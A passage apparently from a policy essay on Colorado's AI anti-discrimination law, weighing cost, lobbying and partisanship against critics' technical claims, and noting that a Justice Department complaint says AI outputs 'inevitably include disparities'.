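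None of these objections refers to a critic's technical mistake. As with the platforms, that is only weak evidence against Bowman's hypothesis, and such a reference could still turn up in the many hours of committee hearings. But there is documented evidence that cost and lobbying mattered in Colorado, and so far there is none for underclaiming.

Partisanship explains only part of the history. The 2024 bill passed the Colorado House 41 to 22, with most Republicans against it, and a Republican administration led the later opposition. But Polis and Newsom, both Democrats, also had doubts, and Robert Rodriguez, the Democrat who sponsored the first Colorado law, sponsored its weaker replacement alongside several Republicans.

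In its complaint, the Justice Department argues that the outputs of these systems "inevitably include disparities", so a duty to prevent them would push companies into adjusting results by race and sex. The department didn't try to show that critics had exaggerated AI bias. "Inevitably" goes further than the research, since some of the models Gao and colleagues tested had no clear racial gap.
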